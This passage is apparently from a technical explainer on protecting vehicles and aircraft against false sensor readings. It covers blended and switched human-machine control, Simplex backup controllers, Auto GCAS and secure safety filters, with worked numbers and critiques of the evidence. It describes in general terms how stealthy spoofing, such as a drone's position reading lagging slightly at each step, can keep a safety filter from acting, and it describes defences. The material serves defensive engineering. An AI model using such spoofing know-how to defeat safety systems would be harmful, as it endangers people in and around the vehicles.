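The target drops out, and the deviation decays when the assistance is off, provided the pilot can stabilize the aircraft alone. A third limit keeps e small. The program then uses control barrier functions, which keep a system inside a permitted region, to meet all three limits while changing the assistance as little as possible. A solution always exists because switching the assistance off satisfies every limit.

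Uzun and Yildiz tested this in simulations of an F-16 that had to follow a changing pitch angle. They used a standard mathematical model to represent the pilot, and the normal assistance was a copy of that model. The table gives the tracking error compared with the modelled pilot flying alone.

| Assistance | Without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −30% | −13% |
| Steadily growing error | +14% | +1% |
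| Frozen at one value | +8% | −1% |
| Reversed | +62% | +11% |
| Amplified 35 times | +77% | −13% |

The limits contained all four faults, but they also removed more than half of the benefit of properly working assistance. When tested on the growing error, the older method's limits shifted with the disturbed flight and let the faulty command through, while the anchored limits stayed fixed.

In these tests, the faults were in the machine's commands, and the program had the aircraft's true state, x. A false sensor reading would make x wrong, so the program would compare the baseline with an inaccurate record of the flight. The baseline also leaves out wind, so if a gust pushed the aircraft away from it, the program would count the deviation as an effect of the assistance. That error is cautious as long as the pilot can manage alone. But if the pilot is about to stall the aircraft, it is wrong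 to keep the flight close to what the pilot would have done unaided.

### RAIL: from signs of intrusion to a change of authority

RAIL, short for Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop, uses signs of an attack to set the weight. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine three cues, each with a value r between 0 and 1. One is the difference between the curve the car planned and the curve it actually drove, another is a short time to collision, and the third is a lidar pattern that differs from normal data. The risk score is

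risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3 r_curve)(1 − 0.4 r_collision)(1 − 0.3 r_lidar)

If the lidar cue is 0.8, the collision cue 0.5 and the curve cue zero, the risk score is 1 − 0.76 × 0.8 = 0.39. When the score is above 0.3, the system blends the driving program's command with that of a "shield", such as a steering guard, extra braking or a speed cap, and the shield's share grows with the risk. A learning program picks the shield, and a choice counts as a success if no human has to take over soon afterwards.

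Both commands that RAIL blends come from machines. The human can override the result at any time, but the human's command isn't part of the average. The lidar cue can't trigger a response alone, because even at its maximum it only brings the score to 0.3. A false obstacle close ahead also raises the collision cue, and the two cues together are enough to trigger a response. A false reading that hid a real car would lower the collision cue.

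Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in a driving simulator against two attacks that came in five-second bursts. In one, false messages on the network between the car's computers altered the steering or acceleration. In the other, spoofed lidar data showed a false obstacle 4 metres ahead. They compared RAIL with PPO, a standard learning method, and with HACO and HAIM, two methods that learn from human interventions. They counted a drive as successful if the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

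| Method | Success, false messages | Human took over | Success, lidar spoofing | Human took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| HACO | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| HAIM | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| RAIL | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

Without an attack, RAIL and HAIM both succeeded in 85% of drives. Under attack, RAIL's success rate was only slightly higher than HAIM's, and RAIL's rate without attacks varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs. The drop in takeovers is much larger. But Wasif and colleagues do not say who or what played the human in these tests, and a cautious driver would take over more often than a program set to wait longer before intervening.

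Under false messages, the reported share of attacks that ended in a crash or with the car off the road was 34% for RAIL, 65% for HAIM and 75% for HACO. HACO's reported success rate was 58%. A drive can't both succeed and end in a crash, so HACO's two rates must come from different sets of drives or different ways of counting.

The false messages entered after the driving program but before the shield, so the shield could still correct them. An attacker who inserted messages after the shield would bypass it. When Wasif and colleagues removed one cue at a time, the success rate fell most without the time to collision, from 85% to 67%, and hardly fell without the lidar cue. They appear to have run this test without attacks, so the results do not show which cue protects against spoofing.

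### Switching instead of blending

In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) object that blending needs human input at every step, which is tiring over a long task. In their design, one party has full control at a time, and a calculation determines when the benefit of a switch outweighs its drawbacks.

Suppose the machine is in control, and human control would save an amount s from now on. Taking over costs the human h in effort, and a formal request from the machine costs a further c. Without a request, the human actually steps in only with probability p. The expected gain from each option is

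leave the machine in control: 0

rely on the human to override: p·s − h

have the machine ask for a handover: s − h − c

With h = 0.3, c = 0.2 and p = 0.7, relying on an override is worthwhile once s exceeds 0.43, and a request is better once s exceeds 0.67. Relying on an override is never the best choice if p is below h ÷ (h + c), which is 0.6 here. If a system detects that its operator intervenes less often than that, it should ask for help explicitly.

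Banik and Hovakimyan tested this on a simulated drone descending to a set altitude and averaged the results over 1,000 flights. Optimal switching had a cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant automatic control. A simple rule that called in the human whenever the tracking error passed a threshold did worst, at 55.3, because it ignored both the cost of switching and the chance that the human would not respond. Another control program, with preset values of p, stood in for the human. They did not compare their method with blending, so the results do not show whether it beats a weighted average.

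Averaging two routes around an obstacle can steer a vehicle into it. Switching avoids this because the vehicle always carries out one party's whole command, but it is more sensitive to false readings. Banik and Hovakimyan assume that the system knows the drone's exact altitude and speed, and an error in either can transfer all the authority at once. A blend needs only roughly correct readings, since small errors usually change its weight only a little.

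Both methods also rely on a single estimate of the state, which is a serious limitation when two states are plausible. If one set of sensors indicates that an aircraft is close to a stall and another does not, switching commits the aircraft to one estimate, possibly the wrong one. Blending lowers the nose by half the necessary amount, which may be too little to prevent a stall and causes an unwanted descent if there was no danger. Chen and Shin's system instead assesses commands in each plausible situation before selecting one.

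## Backup controllers and safety filters under false readings

To assess a command in several plausible situations, software first needs a way to test whether the command is safe in a single situation. Two well-developed control methods include such a test. A backup controller takes over when the main controller would move the vehicle out of the safe region, and a safety filter changes a command as little as possible to keep the vehicle within set limits. In their basic form, both start from a single estimate of the vehicle's state, which a false reading can make wrong.

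### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is the best-known design with a backup controller. Its main controller can be a human, a neural network, or any program too complicated to prove safe. The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking hard in a straight line, so engineers can analyse it thoroughly. A monitor watches the vehicle's state and switches to the backup when necessary.

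The hard part is switching early enough. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor has to act while the backup can still keep the vehicle safe. If S is the set of all states from which the backup can do so, the switching rule is

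carry out u_main if F(x, u_main) is in S; otherwise carry out u_backup

Here x is the current state, and F(x, u) is the state one time step after command u. The main controller may control the next step only if the backup could still take over afterwards.

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped lorry at speed v, and the backup brakes at 8 m/s². The car needs v² ÷ 16 metres to stop, so S contains every state in which the lorry is at least that far away. At 25 m/s the stopping distance is 39 metres. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car covers 2.5 metres between checks, so the backup has to take over once the lorry is less than about 41.6 metres away.

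S is hard to compute exactly for most vehicles, so engineers use a smaller set that they can prove safe, which makes the backup take over earlier than it needs to. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem by giving a robot several backup controllers and calculating the safe set for its current circumstances. The design kept the robot safe when they injected faults in their tests, which included a real robot following a path. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to make a decision, and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

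### Checking the backup plan at run time

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to prove in advance that the backup works. Their monitor checks a complete plan at every step while the vehicle is moving:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands that should bring the vehicle to a safe end, such as a standstill.
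3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one.
4. The vehicle carries out the first command in the stored sequence.

In the car, a stored sequence might be "hold 25 m/s for one more step, then brake at 8 m/s² until the car stops". If the next proposal fails the check, or the check takes too long, the car starts braking according to the stored sequence.

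The proof of safety is that the vehicle always has a safe sequence to follow, because it starts with one and the monitor replaces it only with another safe one. This holds even if both controllers are badly wrong. In one case study, 15 simulated F-16s had to cross a circle at the same time. Two collided when neural networks alone controlled them, but with the run-time checks all 15 crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

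The theorem does require a correct monitor, an accurate model of the vehicle, and the true state from which to start each simulation.

### When the monitor has the wrong state

Suppose the car approaching the lorry is travelling at 25 m/s, but its speed sensor reads 20 m/s. The monitor calculates a stopping distance of 25 metres and lets the main controller continue until the lorry is about 27 metres away. The backup then brakes as designed, but the car hits the lorry at 50 km/h or more. The collision does not invalidate the safety proof, because the proof applies to a car travelling at 20 m/s.

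Old data can do the same damage. At a closing speed of 25 m/s, a distance reading that arrives half a second late is 12.5 metres too large. In a December 2025 survey, Bulusu concludes that Simplex "does not address sensor spoofing or timing faults" and protects mainly against problems in the controller and its software. One version of Simplex runs the backup on separate hardware so that a fault or an intruder in the main computer can't reach it, but this doesn't help if both computers receive the same false reading.

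Bulusu's criticism is fair for the basic design, but engineers can add to that design. Hobbs and colleagues describe a failure monitor that stops the safety mechanism from acting on a failed or outdated sensor signal. The vehicle then loses its backup until the signal recovers. A spoofed reading that arrives on time and has a believable value would probably pass this check.

If the error has a known limit, the monitor can assume the largest possible error. In the example, if the speed reading may be 1 m/s too low, the backup should take over at about 45 metres instead of 41.6, a small increase. If the reading may be 10 m/s too low, the distance rises to 80 metres, and the car would brake for much of the traffic around it. This approach therefore works well for the small errors caused by noise but poorly for the large errors that spoofing can cause.

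### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

US fighter jets have used a backup controller since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

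The pilot is the main controller in this system, and the backup has one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. Software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now and compares it with a stored terrain map. It overrides the pilot when the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the ground.

The designers also had to make sure that the system didn't override pilots who were flying low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that the system would not be a nuisance if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots in a 45-degree dive, an aircraft loses about 220 metres of height in that time, so an error of that size in the measured height could use up the whole 1.5 seconds.

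The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots can interrupt a manoeuvre, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. One pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false pull-up, so a system that acted more readily might have saved fewer people.

Auto GCAS also checks for failed components, missing signals and values outside a reasonable range, and it does not act while a component it needs has failed. Without these checks, a broken navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Like the redesigned MCAS, Auto GCAS leaves the pilot unprotected when its data fail. This is reasonable if the pilot can usually fly safely without it at that moment, but the two problems are not entirely independent, because a navigation failure in cloud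 could also disorient the pilot.

Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, has a very good record. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the developers, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 F-16s and 12 pilots. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one in Alaska in June 2020. Its pilot reportedly became disoriented while flying on instruments, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. Early versions had problems with their data, Asia Times reports, and engineers reworked the system between 2003 and 2010. By the end of testing in 2010, it had performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If real flights resemble the tests,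 the failure rate per pull-up is probably below 0.2%.

More aircraft are getting Auto GCAS. The US Navy will start installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel's air force will soon fit it to F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

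A count of saved aircraft leaves out needless pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The two rescues described above are strong evidence that a backup controller can correct human error, but they show little about spoofing because they involved pilots who could not fly safely and no known false readings. Auto GCAS looks up the terrain by the aircraft's position, so a false position could cause errors, as it does in airliners' terrain warning systems. An F-16 pilot would have to interrupt a manoeuvre triggered by such an error, whereas an airline pilot can ignore a false warning.

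### Limiting the command

A backup controller replaces the whole command, so the vehicle may suddenly brake as hard as it can. A safety filter intervenes more gently. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which measures how far the vehicle is from a limit. It is positive inside the permitted region and zero at the edge. (Uzun and Yildiz used such functions to prevent safety drift.)

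Suppose a drone is flying towards a fence 50 metres from its starting point and receives a new speed command u every 0.05 seconds. If p is its position, its margin is h = 50 − p. The filter allows the margin to shrink by at most 2% per step:

50 − (p + 0.05u) ≥ 0.98 (50 − p)

The left side is the margin after the step. Rearranging the formula gives a speed limit:

u ≤ 0.4 (50 − p)

| Position | Margin | Highest speed towards the fence |
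|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 8 m/s |
| 40 m | 10 m | 4 m/s |
| 45 m | 5 m | 2 m/s |
| 49 m | 1 m | 0.4 m/s |

If the pilot or autopilot commands 5 m/s, the filter does not change the command at 30 metres but reduces it to 2 m/s at 45. Because each step removes at most 2% of the remaining margin, the margin never reaches zero. A drone that always flew at the maximum speed the filter allows would take about seven and a half seconds to get from 30 metres to 49. A larger percentage would let it fly faster for longer but make it slow down more abruptly.

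Noise can make a filter jerky. Jäger and colleagues point out that near the edge of the permitted region, small changes in the estimated state can repeatedly switch the limit on and off. The switching wears out motors and makes the movement rough.

A large error in the position reading is more dangerous. If the drone is at 45 metres but the reading is stuck at 30, the filter keeps allowing 8 m/s and the drone reaches the fence in just over 0.6 seconds.

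### One limit for every plausible state

Suppose one position sensor gives 30 metres, another gives 45, and nothing on board shows which is right. The filter can calculate a speed limit for each position, 8 m/s at 30 metres and 2 m/s at 45, and obey both by keeping the drone to 2 m/s or less. The drone then stays inside the fence if it is at 45 metres, but flies more slowly than necessary if it is at 30.

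The secure safety filter that Tan and colleagues published in May 2025 works this way. It first reconstructs the plausible states from recent readings and commands, and then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_wanted)²

subject to u ≤ 0.4 (50 − pᵢ − eᵢ) for every plausible position pᵢ

This applies their method to the fence. The first line keeps the command as close as possible to the one the pilot or autopilot requested. The second adds one limit for each combination of sensors that might all be correct, after discarding combinations whose readings contradict each other. The term eᵢ allows for noise. If the position of 45 metres may be off by a metre either way, the limit falls from 2 m/s to 1.6 m/s.

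Because the filter enforces its limit for every plausible state, making the wrong state look more likely is not enough to defeat it. If the filter used a weighted average instead, equal weights would give a position of 37.5 metres and permit 5 m/s, which is far too fast for a drone at 45 metres.

Tan and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe if the filter can always find a command that satisfies every limit. They acknowledge that this condition is difficult to verify in general. They had earlier analysed it for sensors without noise, but not yet for noisy ones. When their drone's filter finds no such command, it orders a speed of zero.

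### When no command is safe

If there is a second fence at the starting point, 0 metres, the limits can contradict each other. Suppose the two plausible positions are 0.5 and 49.5 metres, each with an uncertainty of a metre. At 49.5 metres, the drone may be past the far fence, so the filter requires it to move back at 0.2 m/s or more. At 0.5 metres, it may be past the near fence, so the filter requires it to move forward at 0.2 m/s or more, and no command can meet both requirements.

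A speed of zero is a sensible choice here because a drone that is still inside the fences and can hold its position will stay inside, whichever reading is true.

The choice is harder when the vehicle is already moving and can't stop at once. Suppose a drone is halfway along the same 50-metre stretch, with a wall at each end, and can accelerate or brake at no more than 2 m/s². One set of sensors shows it moving right at 10 m/s, and the other shows it moving left at 10 m/s. Either way, it needs all 25 metres ahead of it to stop, so it must brake at full force immediately, but the direction in which it must brake depends on which set of sensors is correct.

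| Command | If it is moving right | If it is moving left |
|---|---|---|
| Full force left | stops at the wall | hits the left wall at 14 m/s |
| No force | hits the right wall at 10 m/s | hits the left wall at 10 m/s |
| Full force right | hits the right wall at 14 m/s | stops at the wall |

Ordering the drone to stop does not help, because the autopilot has to know which way the drone is moving before it can brake. Tan and colleagues accept that some spoofing attacks leave a vehicle at risk whatever it does. An aircraft near the ground can also have no safe option if its sensors disagree about whether it is stalling.

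The best defence is to slow down at the first sign of conflicting readings, which keeps more commands available for later. At 5 m/s, the same drone would need only 6.25 metres to stop, and it could coast for more than three seconds while the software looked for evidence about its direction.

### Tests in simulation and in flight

Tan and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated drone and a real one. Each drone flew circuits near the edge of a square area, 12 metres wide in simulation and 6 metres wide in the real flights. The drone had eight measurements of position and velocity, and the attack falsified one of the position measurements. The drone first flew with an ordinary safety filter, then with the same filter under attack, and finally with the secure filter under attack.

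| False position reading | Ordinary filter, simulation | Ordinary filter, real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at one value | left the area | left the area |
| Reduced to 20% or 25% of the true value | left the area | left the area |
| Extra random noise | stayed inside | stayed inside |
| Shifted by a fixed amount | stayed inside (0.5 m) | left the area (1.5 m) |

With the secure filter, the drone returned to the permitted area and stayed there in every case. The stuck and reduced readings hardly affected its route any more. After the 1.5-metre shift, the real drone kept further from the right-hand boundary than it needed to.

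This fits the earlier example of the car with two position sensors, where the speed sensor could reveal a frozen position but not a shifted one. On the right-hand side, the drone's shifted position was closer to the boundary that the filter had to enforce.

The flights were a limited test of the design. The drone carried two flight controllers with separate sensors, but Tan and colleagues copied the output of one and falsified the copy in software. The two sets of readings were identical before the attack, whereas noise would make two real sets differ. The team did not spoof a satellite receiver, and they falsified only one of the eight measurements, which is the number the design allows for.

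The guarantee also depends on a simplified model in which the drone follows speed commands with a short, known delay. A separate inner controller keeps the drone level and makes it respond this way. If false gyroscope readings destabilised that controller, as in the sound attack Bulusu describes, the drone would no longer follow the model, and a safe speed command might not keep it inside the fence.

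### Attacks that keep a filter inactive

An attacker can disable a safety filter without breaking into it, by falsifying the sensor readings it uses. The filter intervenes only when the safety margin looks small, so false readings that make the margin look larger can keep it from intervening. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Arnström and Teixeira on stealthy sensor attacks that deactivate safety filters in this way.

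Such an attack may need only a small error at each step, as the example of the drone at the fence shows. Suppose the autopilot keeps asking for full speed towards the fence, and the position reading falls behind the true position by another 2 centimetres at every step. The filter slows the drone as usual as it approaches. When the reading reaches 49 metres, the filter limits the speed to 0.4 m/s, so the drone moves 2 centimetres per step. The added error cancels this movement in the reading, which stays at 49 metres. The drone therefore flies through the fence at 0.4 m/s while it appears to be hovering a metre away.

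A detector that predicts each reading from the previous one computes a residual of 2 centimetres, which is easy to mistake for noise. The filter keeps working throughout, and every command it issues stays within its limit.

If the drone has a second position sensor that the attacker can't reach, the secure filter prevents this. Once the two readings differ by more than the noise allows, the filter treats both positions as plausible and applies the lower speed limit. In the February 2025 paper, which covers sensors without noise, Tan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the vehicle's equations, its true state and the defence itself, but can falsify only a fixed set of sensors, no larger than the design allows for. Defences that rely on the attacker not knowing a threshold offer much less protection.

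The protection restricts the drone even when nobody attacks. The filter treats every position within the noise bound as plausible, so a large bound makes the drone stay farther from every fence. If the designers choose too small a bound, ordinary noise can make the filter discard the true state.

### Recovery after an alarm

Detecting a false reading doesn't restore the true one, so the vehicle has to continue with its other sensors. If too few remain, it has to rely on predictions, which failed in Andersson and Dán's longer attacks.

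A safety filter makes it possible to calculate how long predictions will do. Suppose the drone is hovering 5 metres from the fence when it loses its position readings, and wind makes its predicted position less certain by another half-metre every second. After t seconds, the limit is

u ≤ 0.4 (5 − 0.5t)

After ten seconds the limit is zero, because the drone may have drifted to the fence, and the filter then makes the drone move away. If the drone had started 20 metres from the fence, the limit would have reached zero after 40 seconds. With fences on both sides, the drone's possible positions eventually cover the whole space between them, and the limits contradict each other as before.

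Some recovery methods deal with the computer instead of the sensors. Bulusu describes BFT++, in which the backup computer receives each input slightly later than the main computer does. If an input crashes the main computer, the backup discards that input and takes over. Another system, YOLO, restarts computers as often as every 100 milliseconds to remove malicious software, and another computer takes over control during the restart. Both systems rely on inertia to keep the vehicle steady during a brief loss of control. At 25 m/s, a car travels 2.5 metres in 100 milliseconds, which is usually acceptable on a straight road.

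Neither method helps much against a false reading that comes from outside. A position that is wrong by ten metres doesn't crash a controller, so BFT++ doesn't discard it. A restarted computer receives the same false signal as before. Restarting can also do harm if it erases the record of which sensor was faulty, as it did on the Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777.

A third system, Learn2Recover, uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to adjust a drone's control when its motors or other actuators lose performance. This is a different problem from false sensor readings. If a false reading made a healthy motor look weak, a controller that adapted to it would compensate for a fault that didn't exist.

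### When stopping is unsafe

Mehmood and colleagues require a backup sequence of commands to be permanently safe, meaning the vehicle stays within its limits even if it repeats the last command forever. A car can end the sequence by steering to the side of the road and stopping, and a drone can land at the nearest emergency site. Fixed-wing aircraft have to keep moving to stay up, so they can fly in separate circles until a human steps in.

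Whether these endings are safe depends on what the designers included in the model. A stationary car satisfies any rule against hitting things, but the rule may not cover other cars hitting it. In the earlier fog example, a driver at 25 m/s who could see only 80 metres ahead could not stop in time for a stationary lorry, and a car that stops in its lane is the same kind of obstacle. The roadside is safer, but the car has to locate it first. If the fault is in the car's position data or cameras, the manoeuvre relies on the same faulty data that triggered it.

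Circling has limits too. The aircraft eventually runs out of fuel, and without a position fix it drifts with the wind. A 10 m/s wind carries it 6 kilometres in ten minutes, possibly towards a mountain.

Garmin's Autoland, used in light aircraft, takes over when the pilot stops responding, finds an airport and lands there. In late December 2025, it landed a Beechcraft Super King Air near Denver after a sudden loss of cabin pressure, in what SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* describes as its first real-world use. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and, according to the owner, were ready to resume control if the system malfunctioned. Like Auto GCAS, Autoland is designed to protect the aircraft when the pilot can't fly it. Landing needs much better position data than circling at a safe height, so Autoland would be a poor fallback for an aircraft whose position is in doubt.

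An attacker can also exploit a fallback. If a car stops whenever its readings conflict, anyone who can make them conflict can stop it, perhaps on a level crossing or in a tunnel. So the car has to check whether it is somewhere stopping is acceptable, again using a position that may be false.

Slowing down is often a better first response than stopping. In the same fog, if the car continues at 10 m/s, the driver behind only has to lose 15 m/s and needs 53 metres to do so, well within the 80 metres of visibility. The slow car can stop in about 6 metres, or 32 if a human driver has to react first. It still needs a working sensor or an attentive driver to see that far ahead. If it has neither, it may have to stop in the lane with its hazard lights on.
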